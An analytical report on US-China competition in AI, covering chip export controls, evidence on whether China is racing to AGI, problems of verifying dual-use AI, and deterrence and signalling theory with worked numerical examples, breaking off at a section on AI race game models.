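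The contracts rule out a purely civilian purpose for Chinese AI. They do not show whether China wants military advantage or protection, since both goals would require many of the same sensors, drones and planning tools. They are also weak evidence of China's views on AGI, because a military can buy software that recognises ships in photographs without believing that machines will soon match people at everything. The same is true of American spending on autonomous systems.

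Even when states use autonomous weapons in war, the choice of weapon doesn't reveal their goals. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine have both deployed drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Russia invaded and Ukraine is defending its own territory, so an expansionist state and a state fighting for survival have chosen the same weapon.

Other governments learn from these wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe conflict zones as testing grounds for military AI and report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. They judge it likely that such wars speed up military competition in AI. They think the effect on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. A Chinese officer who studies Ukrainian drone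 tactics could be preparing either to attack or to defend.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China's leaders may be directing resources to reaching AGI before the United States because they want a decisive lead from it. Or they may mainly want to spread AI through the economy, expecting the gains to come from using good models in factories, hospitals and offices, in which case they can tolerate being a few months behind the frontier. China's official plans set targets for adoption, which fits the second account but does not rule out the first.

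Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers.

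The analyst Paul Triolo reaches a similar view by looking at the companies. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, have little or no connection to the military and are working on civilian uses. His account is useful evidence against a state-run crash programme in 2025, when he wrote. It is weaker evidence about military use, because an army can download an open-weight model without dealing with the company that made it.

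China's refusal of most H200s is probably the best evidence that it is not in a sprint. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI would arrive in 2028 and that the winner would dominate the world, they would have little reason to turn away superior chips in 2026 for the sake of a domestic chip industry that might catch up in the 2030s. But the refusal set China back less than it seems, because Chinese companies could keep much of their allowance abroad and train models there. The November rule will make that harder, so Beijing's response to it will be better evidence than the earlier refusal.

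There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), although the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as his company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The companies' behaviour matches this ambition. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The purpose was distillation, which means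 training one model on another's answers.

All this is good evidence that Chinese companies want to reach the frontier. It is much weaker evidence that the state does, because the state may simply be letting them try, as the American government does with its own companies. Most likely, Chinese leaders are mainly spreading AI and building up their own supply chain, while several Chinese firms are racing. The main doubt is that a government that was racing would want to hide it, so the lack of visible signs is less reassuring than it would be for something harder to hide, such as a shipbuilding programme.

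The table lists some changes that would help to separate the two accounts.

| Observation | Which account it would favour | Why it would not be conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing gathers its best chips at one or two sites under state control | Racing to AGI | A country short of chips may pool them to avoid waste |
| Beijing forbids companies to publish the weights of their best models | Racing to AGI | Officials may fear terrorists or criminals more than foreign rivals |
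| Beijing buys every advanced foreign chip it can, even at the expense of Huawei | Racing to AGI | Domestic production may have fallen short |
| Most new computing capacity goes to serving ordinary users and firms | Spreading AI | The income may pay for a frontier project |

The third observation would be the most persuasive, because China would have to give up a goal it has made real sacrifices to pursue. Any of the others could have a more ordinary explanation.

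### The same equipment serves every goal

Similar difficulties arise with almost any state, for six reasons. The most basic is that chips and models are general-purpose. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A satellite photograph of the building will not show whether the computers inside are being used to design drugs or plan an air campaign, and their use could change within a week.

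Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues why this is worse for AI than for most technologies. Nearly every military technology also has a civilian use, so they compare technologies on two traits. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely, but if the technology is also highly integrated, inspection is more dangerous because they will see a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

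| | Narrow use | Use throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: inspection is risky, but states need less of it |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection, but can tolerate it | Cyber weapons and AI: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, an inspection thorough enough to verify an agreement would also reveal too many of the state's other secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's tanks. But to check what a large AI model is for, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states in this position will tend to compete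 and conceal even when both would gain from restraint.

They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. AI speeds up conversion to military use. An operator could retrain a crop-monitoring drone fleet's software to look for soldiers, perhaps in hours instead of the months this once took. AI also removes some of the features that observers use to recognise military equipment. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missile launchers to a cargo ship with an AI navigator. The ship would look much like any other cargo ship.

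Vaynman and Volpe do not think this is inevitable. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched missiles and civilian space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos for protection, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart, though that was not the purpose of the move. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies deliberately create a similar distinction by forming a "cartel" with common standards for military AI. The standards might require special chips, separate networks or a cryptographic mark in every military system. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, and note that American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them up to $600 million a year.

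Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the proposal could work only if reaching AGI first did not give a state a massive advantage, if cheating brought only small or short-lived gains, and if compliance did not expose companies' secrets. Those are roughly the conditions under which a rival's hidden goals would do the least harm. If AGI did promise a decisive lead, a state that wanted one would have a strong reason to leave the mark off. Clear labels would also not reveal a state's motives. China could know exactly which American systems were military and still not know whether they were for defending Taiwan or for attacking Chinese ports.

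Daley is somewhat more hopeful about large training runs, which states could monitor more easily than software because the runs need thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a concentrated supply chain. He wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", the ability to separate the one fact an agreement requires, such as whether a run exceeded a limit, from everything else. He concedes that no one knows whether this would work against a hostile state. A record of permitted runs could still reveal how often a laboratory experiments and where its bottlenecks are. Even if the system worked, it would measure a project's size but not its purpose.

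### Much of the progress is out of sight

Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't detect a better training method. Daley notes that efficiency gains let a program achieve more with the same amount of computing, so a rival who counts chips may badly underestimate an efficient program. Some models also gain new abilities when given more computing time to answer, which involves no further training run for a rival to observe.

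OpenAI's o1, the company's first "reasoning" model, shows how much a release can reveal. Arbel and Tokson recount that researchers had long suspected that letting a model work through a problem at length would help, but could not be sure until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The company disclosed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson fairly use the episode to argue that leads are short. OpenAI also chose when outsiders learned about the advance, because they learned about it when the company put the model on sale.

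Companies may not always make that choice. Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that commercial incentives would keep breakthroughs fairly public. But in November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A foreign government that judged American capabilities by the products on sale would underestimate them. If a company did withhold a model, that government would have to guess whether the company was being careful or the US government had found a use for the model.

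### Companies have goals of their own

Private companies build the strongest AI systems, so a state's conduct in AI is partly the conduct of firms that want revenue, prestige or something else. Nvidia spent years arguing for access to China while Washington tried to restrict it. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. A Chinese official who took Nvidia's eagerness to sell as a sign of American policy would have been wrong for much of that time.

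The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a sharper case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might endanger national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

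The company wanted to rule out certain uses while the state wanted to keep its choices open, so a foreign analyst can't infer American military intentions from the limits that an American developer publishes. But the government's refusal doesn't prove that it plans to build autonomous weapons or watch its citizens, because officials might object to giving a private company a veto over any military decision, even one they never expect to make. The dispute is also some evidence against an American sprint, because a government that put speed above everything would probably have tried harder to keep one of the country's best developers as a supplier.

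### Governments are divided

The government that issued the November chip rule was pursuing conflicting policies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. Yet his own bureau, BIS, issued the November rule, which made it much harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad. Agencies seldom disclose that someone else wrote their rules, but the BIS (2026) press release describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

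It is more likely that one group of US officials wanted to keep selling Chinese firms access to rented chips, another wanted to stop the sales, and the second group won in November, than that Washington had let the firms grow dependent in order to cut them off later. A Chinese analyst might still conclude that it was a trap, because outsiders tend to look for one plan behind such moves. A dispute among officials would be more reassuring than a trap in one sense, but it would also mean that the United States had no settled goal for China to discover, and that the next change of personnel could reverse the policy again.

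Chinese policy may be divided in the same way. China licenses imports case by case but lets companies keep most of their chips abroad, which looks like a compromise between officials who want to protect Huawei and companies that need the best hardware now. The evidence for this is weaker because Chinese agencies rarely disagree in public.

### States gain from both bluffing and hiding

Suppose China can make fewer advanced chips than it needs. If it exaggerates its output, Washington may decide that export controls are pointless and relax them. If it understates its output, Washington may see less of a threat and leave the remaining loopholes open. The United States has similar reasons to look strong to foreign customers and weak to a Congress that controls the budget. A rival who knows this will discount both boasts and admissions of weakness.

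Companies' claims about AI also make states' signals harder to interpret. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, advises a government that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He adds that the US government has relatively little say in how AGI is portrayed, because companies have strong reasons to talk it up to investors. A company's prediction that its next model will transform warfare might be marketing, but Chinese military planners can't safely assume that it is.

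Secrecy has innocent explanations too. Honest answers about a cluster could show a rival how fast a country can bring new computing into use, or which building to sabotage. A state seeking security and a state seeking expansion would both refuse to give them, so a rival can learn little about a state's goals from its refusal.

### A lead can change the goal

A government may sincerely want new medicines and higher productivity from AI, and then find that the same systems would let it disable a rival's radar at little risk. Dominating other states would then be easy, even if the government had never planned to do it. Its rivals can foresee this, so they have reason to fear its lead in AI as well as its motives.

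In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to make superintelligence safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would still consider safety important once it had the lead. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about safety, and they warn that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Mueller expects both the United States and China to have new leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before AGI arrives, so the leaders who build a lead may be gone before anyone can use it.

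### Is there a race at all?

Some analysts think it is a mistake to search for hidden goals, because states are doing what they have always done with useful technology. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American security circles are preparing for a short race to AGI when the real contest is a long one to spread AI through the economy. On that view, armies buy AI to modernise, much as they once bought trucks, and companies build data centres to compete for customers.

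Arbel and Tokson make the fullest case, arguing that military AI has no finish line, so a state could win lastingly only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They want officials who mean this by winning to say so openly. They also argue that racing ahead helps those behind, because rivals copy methods, hire away researchers and steal files. In the civilian market, customers switch easily between models, and an early lead may not last. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can itself set off a security dilemma.

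This case is strongest on the market, where companies regularly overtake one another, and weaker on leaking knowledge. Arbel and Tokson themselves note that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the factories and skills involved are hard to copy. AI depends on those chip-making machines. They also concede that a lead could last if AI systems began to improve themselves, although they doubt that the gains would compound for long before hardware and power ran short. Rendall and colleagues are less confident of that limit, and say that the role of AI coding agents in building new systems is arguably an early stage of self-improvement.

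A contest can be dangerous even without a finish line. Britain and Germany had none when they built battleships before 1914. If two governments believe that falling behind would be disastrous, they will act on that belief and endanger each other, even if a scholar has proved them wrong.

A choice between commercial gain and power would help to show which a government values more. If Washington mainly wanted sales, it would loosen its controls whenever they became expensive. The November rule is a fair test. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 44 to 62 billion dollars in the following year, though Nvidia expected other customers to make up the difference. The government's willingness to risk losses on that scale is evidence against a purely commercial motive, but the rule's exemption for American-owned buyers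 is slight evidence for one.

The next evidence will come from how officials apply the rule. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, and industry can send comments until 19 January 2027. If the Commerce Department grants most of the licences, market share will look like the stronger goal. If it refuses them and the losses follow, Chinese leaders will have better reason to think the United States is trying to hold them back, but they still won't know whether it is acting out of fear or ambition.

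## Deterrence theory when the rival's goals are unknown

A government may have to decide how to treat a rival without knowing whether it is acting out of fear or ambition. Deterrence theory recommends nearly opposite policies for fearful and ambitious rivals, so the government has to weigh the chance of each. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real payoffs.

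### Two ways into an unwanted war

In 1976 Robert Jervis described two ways a policy meant to keep the peace can cause war. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a set of MIT course notes, presents them as opposite mistakes. In the deterrence model, state A makes a concession, expecting it to satisfy state B. B concludes A gave way out of fear and demands more. When A finally refuses and threatens to fight, B doesn't believe the threat and pushes too far. In the spiral model, A punishes B, expecting better behaviour, but B's leaders become frightened or angry and turn more aggressive. A decides the punishment was too mild, and two states with only minor differences end up close to war.

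The deterrence and spiral models support opposite policies. Suppose state A has stopped selling advanced chips to state B and is considering resuming sales. On the deterrence model, resuming sales would teach B that it only has to hold out, and B would next ask for the machines that make the chips. On the spiral model, the ban itself is the danger, because B's leaders take it as proof that A means to keep them weak.

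The MIT notes suggest several ways to judge which model fits. One is to ask whether the rival is an aggressor and, if so, whether it knows it. A self-aware aggressor assumes that A recognizes its aggression, so it takes any concession as weakness. But some aggressors forget their aggressive acts as soon as they commit them (imperial Germany is the notes' example), and conciliation may be safer with them. It also matters whether the concession adds to the rival's strength. A seat on a standards committee does little for B's army, but a hundred thousand advanced chips would let B attempt things it could not before, and its aims might grow as a result.

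In the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), even a small doubt about a rival's preferences can trigger a spiral of arming. The two players would each almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but each knows only its own preferences. Clearing up a misunderstanding will not stop every spiral, however. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes those caused by the security dilemma, in which a state protects itself with measures that it knows also threaten others. Better intelligence about its rival's fears would not stop such a state, since it already knows this.

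Jervis's deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory in general. Glaser (1992) points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the general theory leaves largely open how expansionist the adversary is and how it will interpret a concession. Jervis's model assumes a highly expansionist adversary that takes concessions as weakness. It also assumes that the adversary knows the defender only wants to keep what it has. This last assumption is especially unsafe when goals are hidden, because the adversary may know no more about the defender than the defender knows about it.

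Glaser's larger complaint is that both models leave out states that are insecure and greedy at once. B might fear A's lead in AI and also want a neighbour's island. A would then probably need to combine firmness with conciliation, because firmness alone would increase B's fear and conciliation alone would encourage its ambition.

### When firmness is worth the risk

Suppose A must choose between restraint and firmness, where firmness means a chip ban backed by a threat of sabotage. The table shows how much A loses under each policy.

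| | B is expansionist | B is a security seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 2 | 5 |
| Restraint | 10 | 0 |

If B is expansionist, firmness stops the project, though A loses some trade and has to put in some effort. If B is a security seeker, firmness harms A more because it starts a spiral. Restraint does A no harm if B is a security seeker, but it lets an expansionist B build a lead and use it.

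If p is the probability that B is expansionist, firmness has an expected loss of 2p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 3p, and restraint has an expected loss of 10p. Firmness is better when 10p > 5 − 3p, which means p > 5/13, or about 0.38. So A should choose firmness even if it thinks B is probably a security seeker, unless it puts the probability of that above 8/13, or about 0.62.

At p = 0.3, restraint is the better choice, with an expected loss of 3.0 against 4.1 for firmness. If A could learn B's type first, it would be firm with an expansionist and leave a security seeker alone, and its expected loss would fall by 2.4, to 0.6 (0.3 × 2). The reduction would be about 3.1 at the threshold, where the two policies have equal expected losses.

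The threshold depends a lot on what an expansionist could do with a lead. If A's leaders believe AGI would give B permanent dominance, they might put the harm from restraint at 100 instead of 10, and firmness would then be better at any p above 5 percent. Two advisers could agree about B and still disagree about policy because only one expects AGI to be decisive. But that belief should also raise the estimated harm from frightening a security seeker, which might strike first or neglect safety if it thought losing would be permanent. If the harm from firmness against a security seeker is 50, the threshold rises back to about 34 percent. Changing only one of these two estimates makes the choice look clearer than it is.

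A's estimate of p may be unreliable. Ben-Haim's *Uncertainty and Deterrence* argues that a planner may reasonably pick the option that looks worse if its outcome is much less uncertain. Suppose A's best guess is still 0.3, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected loss would then be between 2 and 6 for restraint, and between 3.2 and 4.4 for firmness. A cautious government might choose firmness just to avoid a possible loss of 6. Uncertainty about B's goals could therefore lead A towards threats without any new evidence that B is hostile.

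A might also have a less provocative option, such as hardening its own laboratories and power grid. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the key features of a cooperative policy, even when a state adopts it alone. If A's loss from this option were 4 against an expansionist and 1 against a security seeker, it would be better than both firmness and restraint for any p between about 0.14 and 0.67. But B has to be able to see that the measures are defensive, and with AI it often can't.

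### Signals that change the odds

A can revise its first guess about B's goals, because B's words and actions may reveal something about them. A costly signal is a statement or act that a state with different goals would lose too much by imitating. Cheap talk is a statement that any state could make without losing anything.

Suppose A starts at p = 0.5, where it would choose firmness. B then does something that 80 percent of security seekers would do in its position but only 20 percent of expansionists. The probability that B is expansionist falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.2, and A switches to restraint. If B instead does something that 90 percent of security seekers and 80 percent of expansionists would do, p falls only to 0.47. A stays firm, as it would have without the signal, so the signal has no value to it. When A starts from even odds, a signal changes its policy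 only if expansionists are less than five-eighths as likely as security seekers to send it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying up front, for example by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer later if they do not follow through, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

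Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers a possible reason. A state has to pay for mobilisation whatever happens, but mobilising also makes it more likely to win a war, so the same act sinks costs and ties hands. Slantchev's model includes both effects, and bluffing becomes possible again.

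Costly signals mostly show resolve. If state B spends heavily to guard its data centre, its rival A learns that B is determined to protect it, but an expansionist state or a frightened one could be equally determined. To show that it wants only security, B needs to do something that would hurt an expansionist state more than a security-seeking one.

Spending money may not be enough for B to prove its good faith to A. Suppose that A's restraint is worth 4 to a security-seeking B and 8 to an expansionist B, which would use the time to get ahead. Either type would give away 3 in return for that restraint, but only the expansionist would give away 5. Disbanding the unit that plans cyberattacks on A is a better signal. If a security seeker loses 1 by doing so and an expansionist loses 9, only the security seeker will do it.

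Diplomatic statements can carry information even when they are easy to make. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can find new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. A hostile statement, unlike a friendly one, could therefore end up harming the government that makes it, which gives others some reason to take it seriously.

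### The promise inside a threat

B also has to guess what A wants, so A needs to pair its threat with a believable assurance. Schelling gives the simplest case in *The Art of Commitment* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops.

A short formula captures the point. Let b be the value to B of continuing its project and c the cost to B of an attack. Let q be the chance that A attacks if B continues, and r the chance that A attacks even if B stops. Continuing is worth b − qc to B, and stopping is worth −rc, so B complies when

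b < (q − r)c

Suppose that b = 20, c = 100 and q = 0.5. If r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 40 and B complies. If r = 0.4, it is 10 and B defies the same threat. The turning point is r = 0.3.

A's hidden goals affect the outcome through r. Suppose B believes that a security-seeking A would never attack after B had stopped, while an expansionist A would attack 80 percent of the time. Then r is 0.1 if B thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that A is expansionist, and 0.4 if B thinks the chance is even. A's weapons and actual intentions could be the same in both cases.

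A more destructive threat can make up for some of this doubt. At r = 0.4, tripling c to 300 would make B comply. But if A's new weapons also convince B that A will attack whatever B does, q and r become equal and no threat will work. The value of b may also rise if B is a security seeker, because B then wants the project partly as protection against A and has more to lose by stopping when it fears A more.

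The example probably also exaggerates how likely an attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms, though sabotage might be more likely. If q were 0.05 and r were 0.01, B would give up a project worth 20 only if an attack would be catastrophic, causing B a loss of more than 500.

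Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps a rival from starting something, from what he called "compellence", which makes it act. Stopping a project already under way is much like compellence, and that makes A's task harder. When A deters, it can wait indefinitely, and every day on which B holds back and A does not attack confirms A's promise. To compel B, A has to set a deadline and say how much is enough. It must also convince B that more demands will not follow, for example that shutting one data centre will not lead to a demand to shut the next. A has no daily record of kept promises to help it do so.

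Compliance is also more humiliating under compellence, because everyone can see it. A state that never builds a data centre can claim that it never wanted one, but a state that demolishes one under threat cannot. For this reason Schelling saw some use in vague or private demands. Critics complained in 1965 that President Johnson had not made clear what the bombing of North Vietnam was meant to achieve. Schelling replied that North Vietnam might find it less embarrassing to comply with a vague demand. But the target of a vague demand may not know how to comply. Schelling suspected that the United States was itself not altogether sure what it wanted in Vietnam.

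### The case for keeping a rival guessing

Governments often leave their threats vague on purpose. A precise limit invites what Schelling calls "salami tactics", in which the other side stays just within the limit and then exceeds it in steps too small to justify a war. If A threatened to respond to any training run above a published size, B could split its run into two smaller ones. Schelling suggests that a state unable to define its limits exactly may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to.

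Uncertainty can also make a threat believable even when carrying it out would be suicidal. HNN's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, arguing, each trying to get their way. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where anyone might slip, and the other then has to give in or share the risk. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Neither A nor B would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data centre, but either could begin sabotage that might escalate into one.

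Doubt about whether a state is armed can help deter an attack even if the state has no weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power, A, facing a small power, B, that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction. A may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks if it knows B is unarmed. If inspectors always reveal what B has, an opportunist will attack an unarmed B, so B has a strong reason to arm. If B can refuse inspections, doubt gives it some protection, and it may decide not to pay for weapons. Both countries can then be better off than under full disclosure.

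An armed B may hide its weapons, even though revealing them could deter A, because A is also unsure about B's goals. In the model there is a small chance that B is "crazy", which could mean that it might pass weapons to terrorists. Suppose A would lose an extra 20 by fighting an armed B, 5 by leaving weapons with a normal B, and 100 by leaving them with a crazy B. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is crazy, its expected loss from leaving an armed B alone is 14.5. This is less than 20, so the weapons deter A. If A puts that chance above about 16 percent, the weapons make an attack more attractive. Even a normal B therefore has reason to keep quiet if A would take an announcement of weapons as a sign of craziness.

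This kind of ambiguity does not always benefit both A and B. Some opportunists attack B and find it armed, and if that happens often enough, ambiguity can help A while harming B. If weapons are so expensive that B would stay unarmed even under inspection, A gains nothing by tolerating doubt. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Whether the country should stay ambiguous depends on how hawkish its enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

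Baliga and Sjöström also allow A to send a message before B decides whether to arm. Opportunists send the tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, because only they need to know whether B is armed. Doves and hawks have already decided what they will do, so both prefer to send a conciliatory message to keep B from arming. A conciliatory message may therefore come from the most peaceful kind of rival or the most aggressive, which makes tone a poor guide to goals.

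### An enemy with unknown preferences

The case for ambiguity looks weaker when the attacker fears B's strength. In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), A wants to destroy B's bomb if there is one and would rather leave B alone if there isn't. A doesn't know whether B has a bomb, and its intelligence is sometimes wrong. A also doesn't know whether B is a "Deterrer", which never wants to be attacked, or a "Provocateur", which would welcome an attack if it had no bomb, because the injustice would win it support at home and abroad. If B has no bomb, it can prove it by opening its facilities.

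For some payoffs, rational choices on both sides can lead to disaster. B builds nothing, A's intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb, B refuses inspections, and A attacks anyway. This can happen even when the intelligence is very good, because the refusal is also evidence. A Deterrer without a bomb would have accepted inspections, so A infers from the refusal that B probably has a bomb. Suppose A thinks that 98 percent of states that refuse inspections in these circumstances have a bomb, and that its intelligence is right 90 percent of the time. Even after a report of "no bomb", A should still put the chance of a bomb at about 84 percent.

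Better intelligence makes A more cautious. In one of the paper's numerical examples, A knows that it faces a Provocateur. If B has no bomb, the probability that A attacks is 20 percent when the intelligence is right 75 percent of the time, and 9 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time. A attacks more readily when intelligence is poor because it knows that B is then more tempted to build a bomb in secret.

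An innocent state can refuse inspectors for reasons other than the Provocateur's. *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (2017), by the same three scholars, assumes that B always wants to avoid an attack but that A doesn't know how harmful B considers inspections. The same disaster can still occur. This version seems more realistic for AI, because few governments would welcome sabotage of their data centres, and inspectors might learn trade secrets and military weaknesses. Neither version fits AI exactly, because both assume that inspection can prove innocence and that an attack destroys the weapon, whereas B could hide a copy of its model from both inspectors and bombers.

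Jelnov and colleagues expect hidden preferences to be mainly a problem with closed, authoritarian states. They think foreigners can assess the intentions of an open democracy such as the United States nearly as well as its own leaders can. The split in Washington over chip sales to China counts against this claim. Outsiders can see the disagreement because the debate is open, but they cannot tell from it who will win.

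### Doubt about a response and doubt about goals

Whether ambiguity helps A deter B depends on what B is unsure about. B may be unsure about q because it doesn't know how A would respond to defiance. Uncertainty about what A ultimately wants affects r instead, and weakens the threat. Suppose B knows only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and assumes the worst, 0.7. If r is 0.1 and c is 100, (q − r)c is 60, so B gives up a project worth 20. But if B also fears that r could be as high as 0.6, (q − r)c falls to 10 and B continues the project.

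American policy on Taiwan is the best-known case of a state deliberately leaving its response in doubt. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller partner. A firm promise would tempt Taiwan to spend less on its own defence, while neutrality would invite a Chinese attack. With an ambiguous policy, China behaves as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan behaves as if it wouldn't. But China must also believe that holding back is safe. If China thought the United States meant to use Taiwan as a base against it, the same ambiguity would look like preparation for an attack.

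A state can have sensible reasons to hide its goals as well. Jervis warns that if a state seems to have little choice but to cooperate, its rival can threaten to walk away unless it gets more. A security seeker that proves how much it wants an agreement may therefore have to accept worse terms. Still, worse terms usually do less harm than a failed threat or an unnecessary war, so a security seeker would generally do better to make its goals clear while keeping its response vague. An expansionist would prefer to hide its goals, so a rival will not simply take a state's word about what it wants.

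### Where the assumptions may fail

Most of these models treat a state as a single person who has stable goals and understands signals as the sender meant them. Real governments are divided, and a threat can change which faction is in charge. Glaser argues that an adversary's policy may shift because its domestic balance of power changes, without anyone changing their mind. In the first example, A treated p as a fixed fact about B. But if A's chip ban discredits the officials in B who favoured trade, it may raise p from 0.3 to 0.5. A's firmness would then look wise in hindsight, even though it had helped create the rival A feared.

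Goals can also change while a threat is in progress. Schelling observes that starting a coercive campaign brings surprises and gives a government the "opportunity and temptation" to revise its aims. A might intend to stop once B closes its data centre, then find that B's air defences have failed and decide to demand more. B can foresee this, so even perfect knowledge of A's present goals would not reduce r to zero. A signal that also constrains later leaders, such as dismantling equipment that would take years to replace, should reassure B for longer than a promise.

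The two sides may also disagree about what counts as harm. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) explains that deterrence can misfire if they disagree about how much damage a threat would do or how likely the threatener is to carry it out. His example is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch where he grew up. A ban on chip exports could misfire in a similar way. If B's leaders already want their companies to buy domestic chips, A's ban helps bring that about, and A will overestimate how much pressure it is applying.

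The same problem affects the signalling example, which worked only because A knew that 80 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of expansionists would send the signal. No one has watched enough states compete over advanced AI to estimate such figures. If A's analysts base them on their existing opinion of B, those who think B is expansionist will assume that expansionists often send such signals, and will learn almost nothing when B sends one.

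## Game models of AI races and what information does in them

A state watching a rival's AI project must also decide how fast to run its own, and so must the rival. Going faster improves a state's chance of finishing first but leaves less time to make the system safe, and an advanced AI that went badly wrong could harm both countries. Game theorists have modelled this trade-off since at least 2013. In most of their models, the players may be unsure how capable a rival is but know what it wants, so the models need some changes before they can be used to study hidden goals.

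### Trading safety for speed

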